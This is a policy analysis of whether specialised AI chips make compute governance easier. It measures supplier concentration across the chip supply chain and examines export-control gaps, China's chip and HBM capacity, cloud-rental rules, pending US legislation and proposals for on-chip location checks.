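Besides setting thresholds for finished chips, a government can ask or order the companies that make chips or their parts not to supply certain customers. This is easier when there are few such companies, and under the policy claim, specialisation should make them fewer. But a chip depends on suppliers at many steps of production, and specialisation could reduce their number at one step while increasing it at another.

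### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

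Suppose one company designs 80% of all accelerators and two others design 10% each. The index is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600, the same as for 1.5 equal-sized designers. Custom chips then become popular, and four designers end up with 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The index falls to 3,450, or 2.9 equal-sized designers. If two foundries make all these chips and split the work 90 to 10, the foundry index is 8,200 before and after. A government would then find it harder to deal with the designers, but not the foundries.

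### Chip designers

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had designed about 65% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Google 20% and Amazon 5%. The squares of these shares add up to an index of 4,650, and the remaining 10% can add at most 100. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's share, but errors in small shares hardly affect the index. If Amazon had 10%, its contribution would rise only from 25 to 100.

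The DIGITIMES forecast for 2027 implies a much lower index. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship 35% of all accelerators and Google 31%, with other custom chips making up 28% and other GPUs 6%. The index is about 3,000 if one company designs all the other custom chips, and about 2,200 if their design is split among many companies. Part of the fall from 4,700 comes from counting chips instead of capacity, but chip design is clearly becoming less concentrated.

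The custom-chip market is also spreading across more companies. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* reports that Google and Amazon dominated the market in 2024, and forecasts that Google's share will fall to 52% in 2027 as other cloud companies introduce their own chips. Wu (2026), in *Global AI Server Compute ASIC CPU Attach Shipment Mar 2026*, lists ten customers: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Apple, xAI, SoftBank, Fujitsu and ByteDance. Among designers, then, concentration is falling, contrary to the policy claim.

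The market for much narrower chips might become more concentrated, because Nvidia and AMD are absorbing Groq's and Taalas's designs. But Cerebras, SambaNova and Etched still sell their own chips, so the market isn't obviously heading for one or two suppliers.

### Design partners and design software

A cloud company rarely does all the work on a custom chip itself. It decides what the chip should do, and a design partner helps turn that into a layout a foundry can manufacture. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner for TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip as partners for Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia doesn't need such a partner for its GPUs, so custom chips add a step to the supply chain.

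That step is also concentrated. Infomarine's *Broadcom set to dominate custom AI chip market* reports that Counterpoint expects Broadcom to have about 60% of the market in 2027 and Marvell about 8%. *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, is aiming for 15% to 20% in the same year. If MediaTek reaches the middle of that range, the index would be about 4,000. This is only a rough guide, because it combines an outside forecast with a company's own target.

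Concentration among design partners therefore offsets some of the concentration lost among designers. A government that wanted to know which custom chips were coming could learn about more than half of them from Broadcom, an American company. But customers could replace Broadcom more easily than a foundry. Google has reportedly given MediaTek large TPU orders, and a customer with enough engineers can do more of the design itself.

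A partner also has to get the chips made. *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026) describes the three companies competing for silicon wafers, packaging, substrates (the boards that chips sit on) and HBM, as well as for customers. A new partner could win a design contract but be unable to secure enough of these supplies to deliver the chips.

Every chip designer needs design software, which arranges and checks the billions of transistors on a chip. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence each had about 30% of the market in 2024, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States, had about 13%. These shares give an index of around 2,000, the lowest in the supply chain, although a designer who wants to use TSMC's newest processes has few alternatives to these three companies. The US government restricted their sales to China in May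 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Specialised chips need the same software as GPUs, so more designers would bring these companies more customers but wouldn't reduce the number of companies.

### Foundries

TSMC earned a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026) lists the next four as South Korea's Samsung with 5.9%, China's SMIC with 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC with 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries with 3.2%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared market shares) of about 5,350.

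That market includes parts for cars, phones and power supplies. For the advanced processes that AI chips use, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share at about 90%. The real index is therefore between 8,100 and 8,200, almost the same as in the invented foundry market.

Samsung is the main alternative, but its share of all foundry revenue has fallen from 12.4% in early 2023 to 5.9%, according to 张 (2026) in *只差0.5个百分点！中芯国际晶圆代工逼近三星*. An analyst interviewed for the article blames the fall on poor yields from Samsung's 3-nanometre process, which produced too few working chips. He adds that outside customers such as Apple and AMD worry about showing their designs to a company that also sells phones and chips. New orders would take 18 to 24 months to bring in much revenue.

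Custom chips could still weaken TSMC's position, because a company designing its first chip has less invested in TSMC's processes. Anthropic has reportedly ordered chips from Samsung, for example, but the 200,000 chips would be less than 1% of the accelerators that DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship in 2027. Shortages may do more than specialisation to spread production across more companies. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes demand moving to other foundries and packaging companies because TSMC is at full capacity, and Nvidia is among the customers short of chips.

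### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,900 (they add up to 101% because of rounding). The index was about 4,250 in the first quarter, when SK Hynix had 58% and Samsung and Micron had 21% each.

The ranking of HBM suppliers can change fast. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. But the same three companies remain, with a combined 97% of HBM wafer production according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls. A government that wants to cut off a buyer needs all three to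 comply, although customers can still bargain with one supplier by threatening to buy from another.

HBM is also becoming more important to chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 and HBM as the main one after that, and expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. All three makers have sold essentially everything they can produce, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Start-ups can't make such offers, so the shortage favours established designers.

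HBM comes closest of any part to meeting both meanings of "easier to govern", because it has few suppliers and hardly anyone outside AI buys it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips, the silicon that does the calculating. Restricting HBM would therefore directly affect few phone or PC makers, while restricting TSMC's advanced wafers would affect the companies that buy the other 88%. This advantage holds whether the HBM goes into a GPU or a more specialised chip.

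### Packaging and lithography

An AI chip with HBM also needs advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC packaged chips for all four leading American designers in 2025, so the index for their packaging was close to 10,000.

Intel is TSMC's main challenger. Its EMIB method uses small silicon bridges to connect neighbouring chips, and Wu's list of packaging for custom chips contains only TSMC and Intel. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC was still short of capacity in July. Custom-chip companies therefore have a reason to try Intel, and the index would fall slightly if they did.

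Nvidia's share of CoWoS is likely to fall as well. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia will need 780,000 of 1.38 million wafers in 2026 (56%) and 1.2 million of 2.68 million in 2027 (45%). The shift to specialised AI chips explains only part of this drop. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes AMD's gain to demand for processors that run AI agents, and Nvidia now also uses CoWoS for CPUs and network switches. If more CPUs use CoWoS, restricting it will affect more customers who are not the intended target.

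ASML makes all the EUV lithography machines, so that market scores 10,000. Specialisation can't raise ASML's share, and could only make its monopoly less important if designers moved to older processes that don't use EUV. Even then, most of them would depend on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and the main alternative supplier of those is Nikon in Japan. Foundries and memory makers also need equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

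### Counting countries instead of companies

An export rule binds every company in a country, so a government may care more about how many other governments it has to persuade than about how many companies there are. The table shows the index recalculated after adding together the shares of companies headquartered in the same country.

| Step | Index by company | Index by country | Likely effect of more specialised chips on the company index |
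|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, end of 2025 | 4,700 | at least 8,100 (mainly US) | Lower |
| Design partners, 2027 forecast | 4,000 | 4,900–5,600 (US, Taiwan) | Little change, but more chips go through this step |
| Design software, 2024 | 2,000 | at least 3,900 (mainly US) | None |
| Advanced foundries, 2025 | 8,100–8,200 | 8,100–8,200 (mainly Taiwan) | Slightly lower |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | 3,900 | 7,200 (South Korea, US) | Little |
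| Advanced packaging, 2025 | nearly 10,000 | nearly 10,000 (Taiwan) | Slightly lower |
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 (Netherlands) | None |

The spread of chip designers matters less for the number of governments involved. Seven of the ten companies on Wu's list are American, two are Japanese and one is Chinese. If Google and Microsoft replace some of their Nvidia GPUs with their own chips, the US government has to deal with more companies but no additional governments.

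The index doesn't measure how easily a customer could replace a supplier. If a market has two equally large foundries, the index is 5,000 whether a chip designer can use either foundry or depends entirely on one because the other can't make its chip. The index is lower for HBM than for foundries, but a country cut off from all three HBM makers would need years to build a replacement.

### Designs that avoid a chokepoint

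Some specialised chips don't need several of these suppliers. Groq's first chip, which governments might consider highly specialised, used only SRAM for memory, so it needed no HBM or CoWoS. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14-nanometre process, so it didn't need TSMC's factories or EUV machines either. It therefore avoided four chokepoints that apply to an Nvidia GPU, but it still needed American design software and older lithography machines.

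A chip designer who prioritises memory over arithmetic loses less by staying two process generations behind, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. One bit of SRAM takes 0.027 square micrometres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 0.021 on both its 5-nanometre process and its main 3-nanometre one. The 500 MB on an LPU would therefore take 108 square millimetres at 7 nanometres and 84 at 3 nanometres, counting only the memory cells.

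The drawback of Groq's design is the number of chips it needs. Its first chip held 0.23 GB, so storing a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would take 305 of them. Other designs avoid only one or two of the supply-chain chokepoints. Cerebras uses no HBM, but TSMC makes its wafers, and TSMC also makes the Taalas HC1.

A designer can also avoid HBM without specialising, by building a slower chip. A chip with a tenth of an H100's arithmetic speed needs a tenth of its bandwidth, or 335 GB per second, to keep the same ratio between the two. Eight channels of ordinary DDR5 memory can supply 358 GB per second. Ten such chips would match one H100's nominal speed and bandwidth without HBM or CoWoS, but they would use more electricity and spend more time exchanging results.

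China has built very large computers along these lines. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* points to two from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, which appear to use 14-nanometre chips with ordinary DDR4 memory. They were among the fastest in the world at scientific calculations. This doesn't show that they would be good at generating text, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a computer can do this.

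### Gaps in the controls on HBM

The December 2024 controls on HBM were an attempt to use one of these chokepoints. They apply to memory from all three makers, so in principle they closed the market to China, but AI Frontiers describes four gaps in them.

The largest leak came from purchases made before the controls began. The US government had signalled for nine months that they were coming, and Huawei and Baidu used that time to buy 6 million HBM stacks from Samsung. Chinese companies then bought 7 million more in the month between the announcement and the rules taking effect. Epoch AI values those 7 million at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

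The equipment rules also left gaps. The United States claims authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains a chip made with American technology, which includes nearly all such equipment made outside China. But it exempts companies in Japan and the Netherlands, whose own rules allow sales of older DUV machines. AI Frontiers adds that the rules don't cover tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that makes the stack thinner and will probably be necessary for future HBM.

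Exceptions for particular companies weakened the controls further. American officials put 140 organisations on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a licence, but left out CXMT, China's leading memory maker. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. Concentration can therefore make cooperation harder, because a supplier with few rivals may have a lot to lose from a ban, and its government may be willing to defend its interests.

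The last gap came from the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple chips so that Chinese buyers could remove it. SemiAnalysis judged from the companies' later revenues that this trade had stopped.

AI Frontiers recommends ending the servicing of ASML's machines in China, controlling hybrid bonding tools, adding CXMT to the Entity List and announcing future rules with very little notice. It would put speed ahead of complete agreement with allies. Moving faster would have prevented much of the stockpiling, but it would also give less notice to the allies who control most of the suppliers, and they might not cooperate. The Dutch government, for example, could resent the surprise and decline to stop the servicing.

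### What China can design and make

Chip design isn't China's main weakness. Huawei designs its own Ascend accelerators, and ByteDance is on Wu's list of companies with custom chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, according to Geopolitical Monitor, an online publication on international affairs. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one computer that competes with an Nvidia system of 72 GPUs.

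The article's figures suggest that Huawei's 384-chip system and Nvidia's 72-chip system perform about equally, although the article says Huawei's outperforms Nvidia's. By its estimates, a 910C has about 40% of the performance of an H100, so 384 of them equal about 154 H100s. An H100 has 45% to 61% of the performance of a B200, so 72 B200s equal 118 to 160 H100s. Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips and considerably more electricity for the same work, and it uses 3,072 stacks of HBM. Huawei has also announced systems with 8,192 and 15,488 chips.

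This strategy depends on making chips in large numbers, and SMIC can't buy EUV machines. It has to print its finest layers in several passes with DUV machines, which takes longer and produces more defective chips. Its 5.4% share of foundry revenue is a poor guide to its output of accelerators. 张 attributes its recent growth to parts for PCs and to power-management and networking chips, which use older processes. AI has raised demand for these chips too, so SMIC can profit from the AI boom without catching up with TSMC.

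CXMT is growing quickly in ordinary memory. Geopolitical Monitor puts its share of the DRAM market at about 5% in 2024 and 8% at the end of 2025, when it was making 270,000 wafers a month. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron a combined 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwanese makers account for some of the remaining 13%, which leaves at most about 10% for CXMT.

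HBM is much harder to make, because a factory has to stack many thin memory layers and connect them with vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that CXMT was making HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. CXMT was reportedly skipping a generation to develop HBM3, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders. It has probably stockpiled enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would struggle to expand after that.

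AI Frontiers' best guess, which it warns is highly uncertain, is that Chinese companies can make about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. The number of accelerators depends heavily on whether "dies" means whole stacks or single layers. With eight stacks per accelerator and 70% of the finished accelerators working, 7 million stacks are enough for 612,500. But a die is normally a single layer, and an HBM3 stack has at least eight memory layers, so 7 million individual dies are enough for fewer than 77,000 accelerators. The lower figure would make the HBM control look far more effective.

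### Does specialisation help a country with weaker factories?

A country in China's position has good reasons to consider specialised chips. An SRAM-based chip would need neither foreign HBM nor EUV machines. A chip with a built-in model doesn't need HBM either. TSMC makes one such chip, the HC1, on a 6-nanometre process, which is not far from what SMIC can do.

But these designs use much more silicon. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If SMIC made SRAM chips of that size with 500 MB of memory each, it would need more than two wafers, even with no defects, to hold a 70-billion-parameter model that fits in one GPU's HBM. Switching to SRAM would therefore replace a shortage of memory with a worse shortage of foundry capacity. The SRAM chips would run the model much faster, but a country short of advanced wafers might prefer to serve more people at ordinary speed.

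Chips with a model built in use silicon more efficiently, but each new model would need another production run on the same scarce equipment, and Chinese developers release new models every few months. Neither kind of chip helps much with training large models.

Huawei's choices are further evidence of this. It has more reason than almost any other company to design chips without HBM, yet it bought millions of stacks while it could and announced its own HBM in September 2025. It evidently thinks large, fairly general accelerators are worth the trouble of getting HBM. Specialisation might give China faster inference for some services, but so far China hasn't relied on it to get around the controls.

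### How long the chokepoints will last

Supporters of compute governance can reply that it hardly matters how many companies design chips as long as they all depend on the same manufacturers. Custom chips have not reduced this dependence. Tom's Hardware describes Broadcom's new custom-chip platform, which can hold up to 12 stacks of HBM. The first product built on it combines four 2-nanometre processor dies from TSMC with six memory stacks. SK Hynix argues that rivals can't quickly copy its experience in production, quality and customer trust. The company has an interest in saying so, but Samsung's rapid gains show that an experienced memory maker can catch up faster than a newcomer like CXMT.

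Critics reply that every restriction gives the target a reason to build substitutes. Geopolitical Monitor argues that controls slow the development of a Chinese supply chain but also make it inevitable, because Chinese companies can't plan around American chips that Washington may ban, allow and ban again. The history of the H20 supports this. The Next Platform expects the HBM control to give the United States only a little extra time, and sees the main benefit as more memory for everyone else. Epoch AI's figures support this view of the benefit. China was a major buyer in 2024, but American designers took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025.

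However, China was paying for substitutes long before these chip controls began in 2022. It adopted its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, and CXMT received 24 billion yuan of capital in 2017 and completed its first factory in 2020. The controls added a guaranteed market. Without them, Huawei would have little reason to buy HBM2 from CXMT when it could get better memory from South Korea, and CXMT would find it harder to gain experience. Restrictions may therefore speed up a programme that subsidies had already started, while making it more expensive and denying it the best equipment.

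Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that building controls into chips is practical while manufacturing is concentrated, but that this period is shrinking. He cites an estimate that the most ambitious mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. If CXMT is three to four years behind, it could match today's best memory before these mechanisms are widespread, though it might still be just as far behind the leaders, who would also have improved.

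CXMT's lag behind SK Hynix and Samsung is therefore a better sign of whether the chokepoint is holding than its output alone. If CXMT starts large-scale production of HBM3 but they have moved two generations ahead, China will have more accelerators, but these will still be clearly worse. If the lag shrinks with every generation, the controls will work only for a limited time. Specialisation would matter most if Chinese developers decided that chips without HBM were good enough for most inference, because the control would then lose much of its effect even if CXMT never caught up.

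## Judging whether the rules can be enforced

Most export rules apply only when an exporter ships a chip and declares who will receive it. The chip then works for years, during which its owner can sell it, move it to another country or let others use it over the internet. A government may therefore define a chip precisely and have influence over every factory that could make it, yet still not know who is using it. How hard it is to find out depends at least as much on how the maker does business as on the chip's design.

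### Three chips, four questions

Nvidia sells GPUs such as the H100 openly, to server makers, cloud companies and universities. Google mostly keeps its TPUs in its own data centres and rents them out. A small firm with a specialised inference chip may sell it in racks, as Etched began to do in July 2026. The table compares these three ways of doing business on the same questions.

| Question | GPU sold openly | Custom chip its designer keeps and rents out | Inference chip sold by a small firm |
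|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips? | Many buyers, often supplied through intermediaries | The designer | A small number of customers |
| Can the holder resell them? | Easily | Only by dismantling its own data centre | Yes, but the next buyer needs the maker's help |
| Can someone abroad use them? | Yes, if the owner rents them out | Yes, renting is the normal way to use them | Yes, if the owner rents them out |
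| Who else needs them? | Scientists, engineers and many other businesses | The designer's own products and its cloud customers | Hardly anyone outside AI |

Officials call it diversion when a chip ends up with someone the government has not approved, usually after one or more resales. GPUs are the obvious target because they are small and expensive, run standard software, and can be used without needing anything from Nvidia. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions one suspected case, in which US officials believe Megaspeed, a Singapore company, passed on Nvidia chips.

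A TPU in Google's own building is much harder to divert because no sale takes place. Google knows where each chip is and would notice a missing rack. A thief would also struggle to use stolen TPUs, since they work in large linked groups with cooling, networks and software that Google designed for its own data centres.

Inspection also takes less work when chips are kept in fewer places. Suppose 5% of the chips at a large site have disappeared. An inspector who checks randomly chosen serial numbers needs to check 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and the number is almost the same for 10,000 chips as for 100,000. If 100,000 chips are split among ten large data centres, she needs 590 checks in total. If 1,000 buyers hold 100 chips each, she has to visit 1,000 sites and make 45 checks at each, or 45,000 in total.

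Custom chips such as the TPU are easier to keep track of because the designer is usually also the owner, not because they are specialised. A Microsoft data centre full of Nvidia GPUs is about as easy to inspect as one of Google's, and TPUs lose much of their advantage when Google supplies them to data centres it doesn't run, as it has begun to do.

The small firm's inference chip has different advantages for enforcement. It has few buyers and hardly any second-hand market. Poor software also makes smuggling less useful. Golden and colleagues needed Groq's engineers to get Llama running, so a smuggled rack would have been nearly useless without the company's cooperation. That protection weakens as the software improves. But a start-up has fewer people than Nvidia to check its customers, and it has a strong reason not to ask many questions if its survival depends on one large order.

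Owners can rent out any of the three kinds of chip, but renting is the main gap in enforcement for the custom chip, because nearly all outsiders who use it rent it. A customer abroad can train a model on TPUs without any hardware crossing a border. Renting does give a regulator one advantage, since the operator can close an account the same day, while a sold chip keeps working until it breaks. But the operator has to know who the customer is, and the company that signs the contract may be acting for another.

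### Subsidiaries outside China

Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in another country. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

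A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement still applied to exports to Chinese-owned subsidiaries, wherever they were. The delay may have weakened the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relays a claim that Chinese firms had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through such subsidiaries. The guidance did little about chips already delivered, because it let bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing them until further notice.

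The licence requirement covers custom chips as well as GPUs, since it applies to everything above the performance thresholds of ECCN 3A090. In practice it matters less for TPUs, which Google rarely delivers to anyone. Another problem with custom chips is that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could design its own and order it from TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports that McGuire, an expert who follows the controls, pointed out that the May guidance left unclear whether BIS was enforcing its rule on such orders.

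The November 2026 rule deals with this more directly. Morrison Foerster explain that it leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is restricted, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. As more companies design their own chips, this check on foundry customers matters more relative to checks on buyers of finished GPUs.

### Renting across a border

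For years, Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could legally rent thousands of them. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules don't apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed the position in 2014, well before the arrival of large language models.

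The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap without declaring cloud computing to be an export. It still regulates the hardware, through the licence for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The exporter needs that licence only if it knows of this use, but several further provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains.
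- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Building an American chip into a foreign-made server makes no difference, however small the American share of the server's value.
- Operators that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's list of covered hardware includes everything in 3A090 except separately sold HBM, so custom chips are covered. The threshold of 758 H100s is equivalent to about 325 of Google's Ironwood TPUs or fewer than 1,200 of Amazon's Trainium2s.

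A patient developer could still train a respectable model without a licence by staying below the threshold. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter run from earlier sections would take about 255 days on 758 H100s, the most the threshold allows, instead of 193 days on 1,000. At its peak, Meta's largest Llama 3 run used almost 22 times as many H100s as the threshold allows, so the rule is aimed at large developers.

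The rule also has limits that matter especially for custom chips. The licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so TPUs that never leave the United States appear to be outside it, even if a Chinese company rents them. Chips below the 3A090 thresholds don't trigger the rule in any quantity, and these could include an SRAM chip whose arithmetic performance has been reduced to stay under the thresholds.

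Enforcement then depends on what the operator knows about its customers. BIS requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. A cloud company can do this for a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but it would be much harder for a reseller with many small accounts. The deadline for existing services has not yet passed, so there is no evidence yet of how well operators will do it.

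### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so including the measures in it is a good way to get them passed.

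The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, said it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The November rule already does part of this, but a future administration could withdraw that rule much more easily than it could undo a law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ban as also covering "Blackwell-calibre" chips from other makers. If so, it would cover Google's Ironwood, which has about the same peak performance as Nvidia's Blackwell B200.

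The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said that negotiators had softened it but that it would still block several critical tools that are now allowed. It would affect custom chips only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce any advanced design.

The Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of chips after they leave the country. Its sponsors defined the chips by export class from the start, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows, so an exported TPU or inference chip above the thresholds counts in the same way as a GPU. The most detailed version is one that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed for the defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods:

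- inspectors count the chips at the customer's site,
- a reliable company, normally one with its headquarters in the United States, certifies that it still has all of them under its control,
- or the chip answers signals that reveal roughly where it is.

Certification suits a company like Google, which runs its own chips and would only have to confirm its own inventory. A start-up that sells racks to foreign customers would more often need inspections or signals. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chip, so the duty falls on the growing number of designers, not on TSMC.

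Huizenga's timetable is slow. The department would have a year to issue its final rule, two years to study stronger measures and up to two more to require them, so those measures might not be required until the end of 2030. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises an earlier version for its long deadlines and for describing inspections as "periodic". A customer that can predict an inspection can move evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the department could fix the problem in its regulations.

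The bills have had broad support in Congress. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called the Senate Banking chairman's endorsement on 3 December significant. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover custom chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on subsidiaries | In force since May | Yes, above the 3A090 thresholds |
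| Licence for remote use | In force since 19 November, with 90 days for existing services | Yes, in data centres outside the United States |
| Chip Security Act | In the defence bill, not yet law | Yes, if exported for AI data centres |
| AI Overwatch Act | In the defence bill, not yet law | Apparently, if they match Blackwell |
| MATCH Act | In the defence bill, not yet law | Indirectly, through factory equipment |

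### Checking where a chip is

Signals can locate a chip because no message travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

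If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, or 600 if the signal travels by radio at the full speed of light. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. The method is less useful near a border, and it fails if someone copies the secret key.

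In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less doubtful. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about it.

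Location checks would help most with openly sold GPUs, where resale is the main danger. They would add little for TPUs in Google's own buildings. They would do nothing about renting, because a chip in Singapore reports the same location whoever is using it.

### Limiting what a chip can do

Other proposals would restrict the chip itself. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, suggested a "fixed set", in which each chip can exchange data at full speed only with a small, preset group of other chips. A customer could run models on each group but not easily join many groups into a cluster for training.

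In the imaginary training run, exchanging adjustments took 0.7 seconds of each 4.4-second step, over a link of 400 gigabits per second. If chips in different sets could exchange only 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take 280 seconds. But researchers have developed training methods that exchange adjustments only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the wait would average 0.56 seconds per step. A fixed set would therefore stop ordinary large-scale training, but it might only inconvenience a developer who accepts such a method and the possible loss of model quality. The H800, which Nvidia made by slowing the H100's links, suggests that relying on communication limits alone is risky.

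The right size of a set also depends on the chip. Eight H100s can easily serve a 70-billion-parameter model, while eight of Nvidia's SRAM-based LPUs can't hold one. But a full rack of 256 LPUs has the same TPP as 155 H100s. A regulator would have to choose a size for each kind of chip and reconsider it whenever memory capacities changed.

A proposal from July 2026 goes further, with hardware that slows AI work on command. The main difficulty is delivering the command. An owner who expects it can disconnect the chip from the network, so the chip would have to slow down by default unless it regularly received permission to continue. It would also have to distinguish AI work from other work, because a GPU multiplies matrices for weather forecasts as well as for language models, and a mistake would disrupt a customer who had nothing to do with AI. On a chip that can run only transformers, the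 designer could slow everything. Such specialisation would make the rule easier to apply, but few companies are buying these chips.

None of these restrictions is close to becoming law. Huizenga's version states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or a device that stops chips working outside a permitted area.

### The cost of many designs

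Every on-chip measure has a fixed cost for each design, because engineers have to build it in and outsiders have to test whether it can be defeated. If this costs $50 million, it would add about $5.50 to each of the 9.1 million GPUs that DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship in 2027. For Anthropic's reported run of 200,000 chips, the same work would cost $250 per chip. A start-up that sells 10,000 chips would pay $5,000 per chip, enough to remove much of its price advantage.

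The $50 million figure is invented, but the pattern would be the same with another. Ten designers with one chip each would spend $500 million in total, where a monopolist would spend $50 million, and they would have to repeat much of the work for every generation of chips. The main constraint may be staff rather than money, because a regulator needs engineers who can read confidential chip designs and find weaknesses in them, and few such people work for governments.

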